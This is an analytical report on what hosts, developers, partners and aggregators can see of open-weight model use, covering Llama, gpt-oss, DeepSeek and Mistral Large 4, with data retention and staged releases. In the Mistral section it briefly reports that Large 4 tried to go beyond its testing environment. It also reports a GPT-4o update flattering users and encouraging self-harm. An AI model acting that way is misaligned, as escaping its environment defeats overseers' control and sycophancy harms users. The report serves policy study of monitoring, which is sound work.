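# What hosted inference services reveal about the use of open-weight AI models

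## Who runs an open-weight model and what each party can see

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so other people can download and run it. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that encode the patterns a model learned in training. Examples include Meta's Llama models and many models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral AI. Other developers keep the weights of their main products secret and sell access over the internet; these models are called closed. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Companies count and bill it in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

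With a closed model, all inference passes through the developer or a few companies it has licensed, so only a few organisations hold records of who uses the model and for what. Once the weights are published, people can still send requests to the developer, but they can also use a cloud company or a start-up that specialises in running other people's models, or run the model on their own computers. Anyone studying how people use or misuse open-weight models has to rely mostly on the hosted services' records. To judge how well those records represent all use, and whether the most dangerous uses happen where nobody keeps records, researchers need to know who holds which records.

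### What publishing the weights changes

Nagle and Yue (2025) describe the usual path from training to use in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. The developer pays for training, then releases the weights, in most prominent cases through Hugging Face, the standard repository for open models. Any company can then offer the model as a service, and any user with enough hardware can run it for the cost of the computing power. According to an MIT Sloan article on their work, a powerful enough laptop is sufficient.

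A developer cannot easily withdraw open weights after releasing them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, warns that developers will in effect be unable to shut down systems that others build on their weights. Users can also get around a model's original safeguards by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on their own data. Many developers attach licence conditions to the download, which give them a legal claim but don't let them see what happens on someone else's machine.

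The word "hosting" has two meanings. Hugging Face hosts models by storing files for download, while a company such as Together AI or Groq hosts them by running them and returning answers. Partnership on AI uses "model hosting service" for both, but it notes that a company that runs inference can monitor how customers use the model, whereas monitoring downloaded models may be infeasible. When discussing usage records, this report uses "host" to mean a company that runs the model. Hosted use goes through an endpoint (a network address to which software sends requests) that the host operates for its customers. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that the user owns or rents, with no model service in between.

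Nagle and Yue sort hosts by their relation to the developer. In first-party inference, the developer runs its own model. In second-party inference, a commercial partner runs the model under an agreement with the developer, as Microsoft Azure does for OpenAI. In third-party inference, a company runs an open model that someone else trained. Nagle and Yue group partners with the developer, reasoning that the two do not compete. That is sensible in a study of prices, but in a study of who can see what, it would hide the most important fact about partners, which is that the customer's text goes to the partner and not to the developer. The label depends on the model as well as the company, so one cloud company can be a partner for one model and a third party for another whose licence allows anyone to serve it.

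### One request, five routes

Suppose a software firm sells an app that summarises letters by sending them to an open-weight model. The end user who pastes in a letter, the firm that holds the account and pays the bill, and whoever runs the model may all be different parties.

An observer can have four levels of information about such traffic:

- **Text:** the letter and the summary themselves.
- **Account:** who the paying customer is, with a name, an email address and billing details.
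- **Metadata:** records about the request without its text, such as the time, the model, the token count and an account number.
- **Totals:** sums over many requests, such as tokens per model per week.

A model provider can read a prompt without seeing which user sent it. According to DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?*, the company removes personal metadata such as IP addresses before it passes on its chat users' prompts, so the model provider sees only DuckDuckGo as the sender.

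On the developer's own API (the interface through which one program calls another), the developer receives the text and knows the account holder. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers names, email addresses, billing data, IP addresses, and inputs and outputs, which Mistral keeps for thirty days on most of its API services to monitor abuse. But the developer directly knows only the account holder. The person who pasted the letter is the firm's customer, not the developer's. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) makes the app builder responsible for managing end users, and describes DeepSeek's service as one part of a larger system, unable to determine the purpose of the use. An app builder may attach a user ID to each request, though the ID need not name anyone. According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit*, the company uses these IDs to tell the app's users apart when it handles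 unsafe content.

The firm could instead use a cloud model marketplace, a cloud provider's catalogue of many developers' models, such as Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS). After a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS staff operate and the developer cannot access. Developers therefore cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS can run the text through classifiers, programs that label content by type of harm. It reserves the right to share classifier metrics with developers, but not text, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If the classifiers suggest a violation, AWS investigates, writes to the account holder and can suspend access, while the developer may learn of the problem only through the metrics. AWS has since begun having its own staff review text for models whose developers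 require it. AWS's *Data retention* lists two such models, both closed ones from Anthropic, and the developer does not receive the text for these either. Individual contracts may entitle a developer to further information, such as usage totals.

A third-party host doesn't need an agreement with the developer to run an open-weight model, and without one it has no duty to report to it. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, runs Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on its own infrastructure. When the app sends a letter to such a host, only the firm and the host can see it, and the developer cannot count the request. A single model can have many such hosts. Nagle and Yue found sixteen inference providers offering DeepSeek-V3 through one interface, compared with two for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.

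That interface was OpenRouter, an aggregator that passes requests on to many hosts. The text goes through both OpenRouter and a host, and neither ordinarily holds the full record. OpenRouter has the customer's account and stores metadata for every request. It keeps prompts and answers only if the customer opts in or an exception for abuse applies, such as for suspected child sexual abuse material. It also has a model categorize a small sample of prompts, and stores the results without any link to the account unless the customer has opted in to wider use. The host needs the text to answer. When a host also requires a user identity, OpenRouter's *User Tracking* provides for a hashed one, a scrambled code in place of the raw ID. If the customer supplies no IDs for its end users, they all look like one account to the host, and a block that one of them triggers can affect them all. The model's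 developer sees nothing unless it is also the host that receives the request.

The firm can also download the weights and run the model on its own server. The text then stays with the firm, and no outside company counts the tokens or bills for them. At most, the developer may know about the download. Mistral collects the usernames and email addresses of people who download its models from Hugging Face, partly to enforce its licence. Mistral can tell from this record who downloaded a model, but not how often they ran it or whether they gave someone else a copy.

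The table shows who usually runs the model on each route and what each party can usually see. On every route, the app builder can also read the text and may be the only party that knows who the end user is.

| Route | Who receives the text | Who knows the account holder | Who holds only metadata or totals | Who sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API (first party) | Developer | Developer | Outsiders, if the developer publishes totals | Other hosts |
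| Partner's cloud marketplace (second party) | Partner | Partner | Developer, if the partner shares metrics or totals | Other hosts; the developer, if the partner shares nothing |
| Third-party host | Host | Host | Outsiders, if the host publishes totals | Developer |
| Aggregator that forwards to a host | Aggregator in passing, then the host | Aggregator | Aggregator, once it has passed the text on | Developer, unless it is the host |
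| Self-hosted server | The user alone | No model service; on rented hardware, the cloud company | No one, though the developer may have a download record | Developer, hosts and aggregators |

### Rented machines and empty logs

A firm can run a model itself on rented GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The cloud company that rents them out knows the firm's name, its payment details, and which machine it rented for how long. This is still self-hosting, because the firm installs the weights and sends its requests to a server it controls. AWS's general rule, the "shared responsibility model", is that AWS protects the infrastructure and customers keep control of the content they put on it. A firm that moves a model from Bedrock, AWS's hosted model service, to a rented AWS machine switches from hosted use to self-hosting. AWS is still its supplier but no longer handles its prompts as a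 model service.

An investigator who has traced misuse to a particular rented machine can ask the cloud company who was paying for it. If the server is in somebody's home, there may be only an internet provider to ask. But the cloud company ordinarily has no log of prompts to search for misuse that nobody has noticed yet.

Hosts with a no-retention policy process the text of each request but may have none of it to examine afterwards. Mistral will turn off storage for many of its API services if a customer asks and Mistral approves the reason. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* excludes services that must store data to work, such as file storage and saved conversations. Arcee, a smaller provider, keeps nothing from its inference API by default, according to its *Data Retention Policy*. A host can still check text as it passes through, and OpenRouter screens even no-retention traffic for child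 sexual abuse material. But the host cannot re-examine the text when new information emerges. If a fraud scheme runs in April and a journalist uncovers it in June, a host without stored text has nothing to check against the journalist's findings, and a host with a thirty-day log has probably deleted the relevant text too.

A host chooses how long to keep its records and can change that choice. Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024) dates the start of that policy to May 2024. Other records last much longer than prompts and outputs. Mistral keeps technical data such as IP addresses for a year from the connection, and customers' names for five years after the account closes. OpenRouter does not let customers delete their activity logs. An investigation that starts late can therefore often establish who had an account, and perhaps how much they used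 it, but not what they used it for.

### Share, representativeness and displacement

Visible share is the fraction of a model's total use that a given observer can see. The figure means little unless one names the observer and the level. For example, a developer that reads the text on its own API and receives totals from a partner has one visible share for text and a larger one for totals. The shares of different observers can't simply be added, since a request through an aggregator appears in both the aggregator's records and the host's. Measuring total use is a harder problem. Partnership on AI considered it "unclear" how far users prefer cloud versions to local ones, and Nagle and Yue regard a complete measurement of open-model use as nearly impossible because of local use. They put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market for language-model inference, but that market covers paid services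 and excludes the use of models on private servers.

Representativeness is how closely the visible use resembles all use in its mix of users, tasks and harms. A larger sample is not necessarily more representative. A random one per cent of requests would serve well for most questions about common uses, while a sample of ninety per cent could mislead badly if the missing tenth contained most of one type of abuse. Nagle and Yue discuss this problem in their OpenRouter data. OpenRouter's customers chose a platform for trying alternatives, so they probably lean towards open models more than other customers do. The data also omit local deployments and security-minded organisations that contract directly with the developers of closed models. Nagle and Yue argue that, on balance, the bias strengthens their main finding that customers underuse open models. That argument is fair for the split between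 open and closed models, but it gives no assurance about harms, because a sample good enough for estimating market shares can still be poor for measuring misuse.

Displacement is the movement of a use from a monitored service to a less monitored one because of the monitoring or the service's rules. It occurs, for example, when someone leaves a host after a ban and continues on a home computer. A hospital that runs a model in its own building to protect patient records also makes hosted data less representative, but its use has not been displaced if it never used a hosted service. The host's own logs can't show which uses have moved, because requests of the forbidden type decline in the same way whether people gave up or went elsewhere. Evidence has to come from the places where they might have gone.

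Some of those places are hosted services rather than private servers. OpenRouter sorts its hosts into those that routinely store nothing, those that may keep text only to prevent abuse, and those that keep it for other periods and may train on it. Customers can restrict their requests to the hosts that store nothing. A user who does this to avoid scrutiny still counts in OpenRouter's token totals, but the hosts no longer keep text that anyone could review later.

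## Llama and gpt-oss on partners' clouds

In a post of 29 August 2024, *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI*, Meta published figures on the growth of Llama, its family of open-weight models, including their use on other companies' clouds. Meta named ten partners, among them AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud, the data company Databricks and the chip company Groq. The figures are too old to show how popular Llama is now, but they are still useful evidence of what a developer can learn about traffic it doesn't handle.

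### What Meta counted in August 2024

| Figure | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Token volume more than doubled | May through July 2024 | Meta's "major" cloud partners together |
| Monthly token volume grew tenfold | January to July 2024 | Some of the largest cloud providers |
| The largest Llama 3.1 model had more unique users than the smaller ones | August 2024 | One major cloud partner |
| 5 billion free tokens a day | Up to August 2024 | Groq alone |
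| Nearly 350 million downloads, over 20 million of them in the last month | Up to August 2024 | Hugging Face |

Meta gave growth rates for its cloud partners but no starting volume, so the doubling it reported from May to July could mean growth from one billion tokens a month to two billion, or from one trillion to two trillion. The monthly rate is also uncertain. It is about 41% if Meta compared the month of May with the month of July, but about 26% if it measured from the end of April to the end of July. Meta reported tenfold growth from January to July, or about 47% a month, only for "some" of its largest providers, and it had an obvious reason to pick fast-growing ones.

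Meta presented the doubling alongside the release of Llama 3.1. That model came out only in late July, so most of the traffic in those three months must have gone to earlier models, probably including Llama 3, released that April.

The only absolute figure for usage came from a hosting company, Groq. Its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, said its free service handled 5 billion tokens a day for more than 400,000 developers, or about 12,500 each if all of them were active. The figure excludes any use by Groq's paying customers.

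The partner figures leave out several kinds of Llama use. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reports that, at the launch of Llama 3.1, Meta announced 25 companies that would offer the model through their cloud services, but the August figures cover only the "major" cloud providers, which Meta did not list. The figures also exclude companies that served Llama without a partnership, firms that ran it on their own premises, and Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, which was running in WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook.

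Use of modified versions of Llama is harder to track. Meta counted more than 60,000 derivative models on Hugging Face. Shopify, the online shopping company, was making 40 to 60 million requests a day to its own fine-tuned versions of LLaVA, an image-and-text model built on Llama. A host might record such traffic as Llama, as LLaVA or as a customer's private model, and if Shopify ran the models itself, no host would have counted the requests. Download figures can't supply the missing counts, and they can overstate use because an automated testing system may download the same file every night.

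Meta published case studies of how companies used Llama. For example, the Japanese bank Nomura used it on AWS to summarise text and generate code, and DoorDash's engineers used it to review code changes. The case studies cover only companies willing to appear in Meta's publicity, so they are poor evidence about ordinary use and provide none about misuse.

The user count is better evidence of what partners report to Meta than the token figures are. Meta could know which Llama 3.1 model had the most users on a partner's cloud only if the partner had counted users by model and shared the result. So at least one partner gave Meta more detailed data than a token total, though it could have shared the number of accounts without naming users.

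That count also bears on how well hosted records represent overall use. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Platformer noted that people with extremely high-end hardware might run the model themselves but that most developers would want a hosted service. Hosted records therefore probably overstate use of the biggest open-weight models relative to small ones, which people can run at home. The evidence from Meta is thin, though, because it covers only one partner in the first full month after launch, when many customers may have been trying the largest model out of curiosity.

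### The revenue share

Meta also had a financial reason to want figures from its partners. The original Llama 2 licence let most companies use the model for free, but it excluded companies with more than 700 million users. On Meta's July 2023 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said this term applied particularly to companies with public clouds, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would have to "make a business arrangement with us" (quoted in MBI Deep Dives, *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update*).

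Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" of companies that offer access to Llama, according to a court filing unredacted in March 2025 and reported in The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*. The filing came from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which thirteen authors accused Meta of training Llama on pirated copies of their books. It did not identify the companies. Meta had publicly listed Azure, Google Cloud, AWS, Groq and others as hosting partners, but being on that list does not show that a company paid Meta.

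Later court papers add little about the arrangement. The *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (2025) cites a press report for it, so the brief is not independent confirmation. In *Order on Sealing Requests*, Judge Chhabria (2025) allowed the parties to keep secret the names of entities with which Meta was "partnering or negotiating", but he did not specify whether they included Llama hosts.

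If a host owes Meta a percentage of its Llama revenue, it almost certainly has to do some reporting, because Meta needs to know that revenue or at least have a right to check it. But a quarterly total would be enough. The host would not have to reveal its customers' names, the prompts they sent or even the number of tokens.

Meta also could not work out token volume from the payments alone. It would need to divide the payment by its percentage share to get the host's revenue, then divide that revenue by the average price per token. Suppose Meta receives $1 million. If its share is 10% and the average price is $1 per million tokens, the host has processed 10 trillion tokens, but if the share is 20% and the price is $2, the host has processed only 2.5 trillion. These numbers are invented because the actual percentages and prices are not public. Free use, such as the tokens Groq gave away, would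 not appear in the revenue.

Outsiders have even less information. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta estimated its total revenue from generative AI at $2 billion to $3 billion for 2025. The order gives no separate amount for hosting.

Judging by the licence and the revenue share, Meta probably knew most about how Llama was used on large clouds with corporate customers. The largest clouds needed a deal with Meta, which could make reporting a condition. A smaller host below the user threshold could serve Llama under the standard licence without reporting anything to Meta, so Meta could not assume that people using smaller hosts had the same purposes.

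### Managed services and rented machines in one catalogue

Even within a single cloud company, the records depend on which product the customer chooses. AWS offered Llama 3.1 through both Bedrock and SageMaker. On Bedrock, the managed service, model developers cannot see customers' text. The user count that Meta published is consistent with that rule, because a total for each model contains no customer text.

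SageMaker is AWS's set of tools for building and running models, and JumpStart is its catalogue of ready-made models. A customer picks a model from the catalogue and deploys it on machines rented from AWS. AWS automates much of the installation, but the endpoint belongs to the customer, so the arrangement is closer to self-hosting than to a shared model service. AWS typically charges for the machines' running time, so the bill doesn't show how many requests the model answered.

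Meta did not explain how its partner figures treated customer-run deployments, so it is unclear what its "hosted" total includes. Suppose a company moves all its Llama work, a billion tokens a month, from Bedrock to SageMaker. The monthly count of Bedrock tokens falls by a billion, although the company still uses the same model and the same cloud company. If Meta's figures covered only managed services, the company would seem to have stopped using Llama.

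Moving to SageMaker also means that Bedrock's abuse classifiers no longer apply, so renting from a large, reputable cloud company does not guarantee that anyone is checking what the model writes.

Microsoft Foundry and Google's Model Garden are the equivalent catalogues on Azure and Google Cloud. They too combine models that the cloud company runs as a service with models that customers deploy on rented machines. Microsoft and Google set their own rules for storing prompts, screening them and reporting to developers, so AWS's terms don't show what Meta learns from the other two clouds. A researcher comparing Llama use across the three would need to find this out for each cloud and each type of deployment, because three figures labelled "Llama usage" could measure different things, and adding them up could be misleading.

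### gpt-oss and hosts that owe no report

Llama's licence gave Meta some leverage over the largest clouds. OpenAI gave up that kind of leverage with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, mainly through other companies' services. It released them under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence that lets anyone run the models, change them and sell access to them, whatever the size of their business. People who pass on copies must include the licence and keep certain notices, but a host doesn't have to sign a contract with OpenAI, share revenue with it or tell it how many people use the service.

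The licence does not require a host to share figures, but a host can choose to, and a cloud company that has other business with OpenAI may have agreed to do so.

Meta could add up the reports it received from Llama partners, although the total would leave out every other host. OpenAI may not even have a complete list of the companies that host gpt-oss. Someone trying to measure its hosted use would have to find those companies and ask each of them, and someone tracing a case of misuse would first need to know which host the person had used.

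### Muse Glimmer

Meta adopted the same licence a year later for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that it released on 10 August 2026. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean Apache 2.0 license" as an improvement on the old Llama licences. Under this licence, even the largest cloud companies can offer the model without first making a deal with Meta, so Meta has lost its strongest means of obtaining usage reports, at least for this model.

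Three companies quickly offered ways to run Glimmer in the cloud, on different terms:

- Hugging Face (2026) worked with Meta to support the model from the day of release, including on Inference Endpoints, its paid service for running a chosen model on cloud machines.
- AWS added it to JumpStart on 27 August, together with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to AWS's *Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen 3.8-27B models now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026). Customers deploy it on AWS infrastructure.
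- NVIDIA, the chip company, offers a trial endpoint. According to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, its own trial terms govern the service and its Open Model Agreement governs use of the model, while Apache 2.0 applies to the base model.

NVIDIA's case shows that a host can restrict how customers use a model even when the model's licence is permissive. The host can set rules for its own service, screen requests and close accounts. But a customer who breaks NVIDIA's trial terms has broken an agreement with NVIDIA. Meta may never hear of it, and the customer can download the model and continue using it in the same way.

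Meta intended much of Glimmer's use to happen outside these services anyway. According to Verdict, Meta designed it for agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) that run continuously on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics chip. This is plausible because compressing each of the 30 billion parameters to half a byte, a common technique, reduces the weights to about 15 gigabytes, compared with 810 gigabytes for the largest Llama 3.1 model in its usual format. Meta also argues that users who run a model locally don't have to rely on cloud infrastructure and a network connection.

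Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* suggests that Glimmer may appeal to companies that want privacy and control over their data. Like the hospital that runs a model in its own building, these companies would be missing from the hosted record even though they had not been displaced. Cloud usage data would include people testing Glimmer and companies that need more capacity than a desktop computer provides, but would miss much of the personal and office use Meta built it for. There is therefore little reason to expect the same ratio of hosted to total use for Glimmer and a model thirteen times its size.

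Meta has also been building its own hosting business. According to *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Meta renamed its Llama API the Meta Model API in July 2026, extended the terms to its other models and dropped the limit that had barred platforms with more than 700 million monthly users. On its second-quarter earnings call, Meta (2026) described selling APIs to businesses as a large opportunity and raised the possibility of selling computing power directly.

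As Meta's API business grows, the company will receive more requests directly instead of learning about them from partners' totals. Its count will still exclude copies of Glimmer running on people's own PCs.

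## DeepSeek and Mistral: the developer's own API

Meta relied on its partners to learn how people used Llama on their clouds. DeepSeek and Mistral sell access to their models through their own APIs, so they can read customers' requests directly. This gives them far more detail than a partner's total would, but only about their own customers. DeepSeek published the weights of its best-known models immediately, and other hosts soon served a growing share of the traffic. Mistral held back the weights of its Large 4 model for 23 days in October 2026, during which the public could use the model only through Mistral.

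### One day of DeepSeek's traffic

DeepSeek's servers processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Chinese time. The company gave these figures in a technical overview of how it ran V3, a general-purpose model, and R1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before its answer. According to the copy of the overview in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the figures cover all requests from DeepSeek's website, app and API.

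More than half of the input, 342 billion tokens, came from a cache of text that DeepSeek's system had already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation that a user is continuing. The day's traffic was 776 billion tokens including cached text, or 434 billion without it. Anyone comparing DeepSeek with another host would need to know whether each host's figure includes cached text.

The overview also says each server processes about 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a list of the company's technical releases, gives the same speeds. At those rates, the day's traffic would have kept about 227 servers busy around the clock. With eight chips per server, that is roughly 1,800 chips.

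DeepSeek did not say how much of the traffic came through each of its three channels. The split matters because app users are mostly individuals chatting with a model, while API customers are often businesses whose own users DeepSeek cannot identify. The company calculated that it would have earned $562,027 that day if it had charged R1's API prices for every token. But the website and the app were free, so this sum doesn't show how much paying customers used the API.

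The overview was meant to show how efficiently DeepSeek ran its models, and one day of data was enough for that. That day is a weaker guide to ordinary use because it fell less than six weeks after R1's release, when many people were still trying the model for the first time. The count also leaves out everyone who used V3 or R1 on another company's servers or their own, so it measures the traffic DeepSeek could see but not what share of the models' total use that was.

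### Why customers went to other hosts

According to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, use of V3 and R1 on third-party hosts grew nearly twentyfold between R1's release in January 2025 and early July. Over the same period, the share of DeepSeek tokens that DeepSeek itself served fell every month.

Both findings rest on data from OpenRouter, whose customers can easily change hosts and so probably left DeepSeek's servers faster than DeepSeek's direct customers did. DeepSeek's share of all hosted use may therefore have been much higher than its share on OpenRouter.

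A falling share also doesn't mean that DeepSeek was receiving fewer requests. Suppose DeepSeek handles 50 billion tokens a month and all other hosts combined handle another 50 billion. If DeepSeek's traffic doubles to 100 billion while the other hosts' traffic grows to 1,000 billion, DeepSeek's share falls from 50% to 9%. DeepSeek would then have twice as much text to study, but that text would cover a much smaller part of what people did with its models.

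Some figures suggest direct use fell. Zhou and colleagues report that visits to DeepSeek's website were lower in mid-2025 than at R1's release, though they warn that data on Chinese users is poor. In China, one measure of DeepSeek's usage rate dropped to 3% within about six months. Some analysts quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* thought this exaggerated the decline, because many people use DeepSeek's models through Baidu and Tencent or in self-driving systems.

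Zhou and colleagues attribute the move to other hosts mainly to the quality of DeepSeek's service. R1 was very cheap at launch, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, but its responses were slow. DeepSeek processed customers' requests together on the same chips in very big batches. Bigger batches make each token cheaper to produce, but every customer waits longer for the first word and receives the rest more slowly.

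By May 2025, DeepSeek's API took many seconds to begin an answer, while Parasail and Friendli, two specialist hosts, began almost at once for $2 to $4 per million tokens. Microsoft's Azure charged 2.5 times DeepSeek's price but started 25 seconds sooner. Some hosts matched DeepSeek's price with a much shorter delay.

DeepSeek also offered a small context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Its limit was 64,000 tokens, while the hosts Lambda and Nebius offered more than 2.5 times as much at the same price. Programmers need a large window to have a model work on a big body of code. A researcher who used DeepSeek's logs to study what people do with R1 would therefore probably underestimate the share of its use that goes to large software projects.

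According to Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek accepted these drawbacks because it had few chips and wanted to keep most of them for research. American export controls had made chips scarce in China. By publishing its weights, DeepSeek could gain users around the world while other companies paid for the hardware to serve its models. The estimate of 1,800 chips for a whole day's traffic fits this account.

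Some customers may also have chosen other hosts because DeepSeek's own service stores data in China. A European or American company might want a host closer to home for legal reasons or to keep its data from the Chinese government. But these customers would also have got faster answers, and token counts can't show whether they switched for speed or for data location. A survey of customers who switched could help separate the two motives, as could a comparison between DeepSeek and an equally slow and cheap host based elsewhere.

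These motives have little to do with avoiding rules on misuse. A programmer who leaves DeepSeek for a faster host is not leaving because of monitoring, and the new host may well check requests more strictly than DeepSeek did. So a developer's share can fall a long way for reasons unrelated to where the dangerous uses went.

It is less clear whether the trend of 2025 has continued, stopped or reversed with DeepSeek's current models. The company released V4 and its weights on 24 April 2026. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a context window of a million tokens, so the model itself no longer gives customers with long documents a reason to leave DeepSeek's API, although each host decides how much of the window to offer. DeepSeek's models roughly doubled their share of OpenRouter's tokens in the first half of 2026, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share*.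 That figure groups tokens by the model's developer, so a V4 request counts for DeepSeek even if an American company serves it. It shows that V4 is popular, but not whether DeepSeek's own API gained or lost share.

### Mistral Large 4 before its weights came out

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on its API. Mistral promised to release the weights at the end of the month, and *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the date as 27 October. Mistral released them two days later, on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*; merve, 2026, *Welcome Le Chonk*, Hugging Face blog).

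Mistral planned to spend those weeks testing the model under real conditions with two groups of users. Anyone could sign up for the public API, while selected developers, cybersecurity firms and government agencies received a version with fewer restrictions and more features for security work. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* describes some of the selected users as "vetted partners". The consulting firm Booz Allen, for example, tested how well Large 4 finds weaknesses in source code.

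The selected testers could show Mistral what the model can do in expert hands, but they could show much less about misuse, because Mistral had picked them and they knew they were taking part in a test. Mistral had to learn what strangers would try from the public API. Use in the first weeks was probably unusual even there, because Mistral charged half price for the first two weeks, according to its *Changelog*, which would attract people trying the model out as well as those with steady work for it.

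If Mistral applied its usual thirty-day retention to the preview, then when it published the weights it still had text from the preview's first day, except from customers with zero data retention. It could have searched the preview text before deciding to release the weights. The oldest text would have expired around 5 November, a week after the release.

The lessons Mistral has described concern the product. Early testers wanted more control over the length of the model's reasoning, so the company added low and medium settings and made the high setting 50% more efficient, according to Stanciuc. Some customers were using Large 4 for penetration testing, in which a company attacks its own software to find weaknesses. This does show how customers use the model, and it is relevant because the same skills would help a real attacker. But Mistral does not appear to have reported any misuse from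 the preview.

Mistral did publish other evidence about safety. It reported that the released model refused 96.6% of harmful cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with about 95% for the preview version. Researchers wrote those requests as tests, so the scores don't show what preview customers asked for or how often they got round the safeguards. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and the company had been able to prevent it. He said this at the launch, so the company must have learned it from its own tests and not from public use.

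Mistral's silence on misuse is hard to interpret. The company may have looked and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or not looked very hard. Outsiders could better judge which if Mistral published even a short report on how many requests it screened, how many accounts it suspended and why.

The preview also used an earlier version of the model than the one people can now download. Mistral continued to train Large 4 during the three weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming tasks done by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%. Someone who gave up on a difficult task in early October might succeed with the November download, so the preview probably understates what the released weights make possible for uses that depend on coding skill.

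In August 2026 Mistral began selling access to other developers' models through its API, starting with GLM 5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai. Mistral handles the text of those requests, so, like the American hosts that took over DeepSeek traffic, it can gain information about an open-weight model's users that might otherwise have gone to the model's developer.

### Can a preview reveal misuse?

There is a serious argument for releasing open-weight models in stages, as Mistral did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer that widens access gradually can watch for unexpected uses, study possible harms and change its safeguards or plans before it releases the weights and can no longer take the model back. The paper gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. After the release, outside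 evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss, because people already had copies.

The GPT-4o case supports the argument well, because the problem came to light only after OpenAI released the update. But the users in that case had no reason to hide. A person who wants to misuse a model without being watched can wait for the weights, and Mistral made waiting easy by giving a date. Three weeks is a short delay for someone planning a fraud or writing malware, and they can use another open-weight model in the meantime.

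DeepSeek gave users less information about when it would release weights. When an updated V4 Pro appeared in August 2026, it was available only through an API, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, could not confirm whether the weights would follow. He thought it likely because DeepSeek had published the weights of earlier V4 models, and he soon added a note that they were out. Users who wait without a firm date risk never getting the weights, but that risk is small when the developer has published nearly all its earlier ones.

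Not everyone with bad intentions would wait for the weights. Some people don't know that a host keeps logs, or don't expect anyone to read them. Others, such as a marketing company that floods a site with fake reviews, don't regard what they are doing as misuse. Waiting also helps only people who can then run the model. Even the compressed version of Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's data-centre chips, so many users would still depend on a rented machine or a hosted service after the release.

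A preview is therefore most useful for finding harms that people cause carelessly or openly, and least useful for finding harms that skilled people plan ahead. A developer that finds a romance scam in its preview logs can expect more of them after release. But it learns very little from finding no sign of an attempt to attack a power grid, because the people most capable of such an attack are also the most likely to have avoided the preview.

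More data does not solve this. Suppose a developer checks ten million randomly chosen preview requests and finds no cases of a certain kind of abuse. If its checks never miss a case, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in ten million preview requests involve that abuse. But the calculation applies only to people who used the preview, so the result would be the same however many criminals were waiting for the download.

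Casper and colleagues discuss a related problem with fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further without receiving its weights. Customers might disguise harmful training data to get it past the developer's filters. The researchers argue that a developer using such a service as a step towards open release would typically not restrict the data, because it wants to see realistic misuse, so malicious users would have little reason to disguise anything.

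This works for people whose only worry is that a filter will block them. Criminals may also worry that the company could give their payment details and a record of their plans to the police, and lifting the filter doesn't remove that risk. The developer would also have to let some harmful training go ahead in order to learn from it, which may be acceptable for spam but would be hard to defend for biological weapons.

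A longer preview would be harder to wait out. A year without access to a leading model would hinder even a patient criminal, but also legitimate users, including those who want the weights to keep their data private. Casper and colleagues consider some technical compromises. In split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines while the developer keeps the rest on its server. Users then need the developer to run the model, so the developer can at least see that they are active. But the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another option is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Large 4's trillion.

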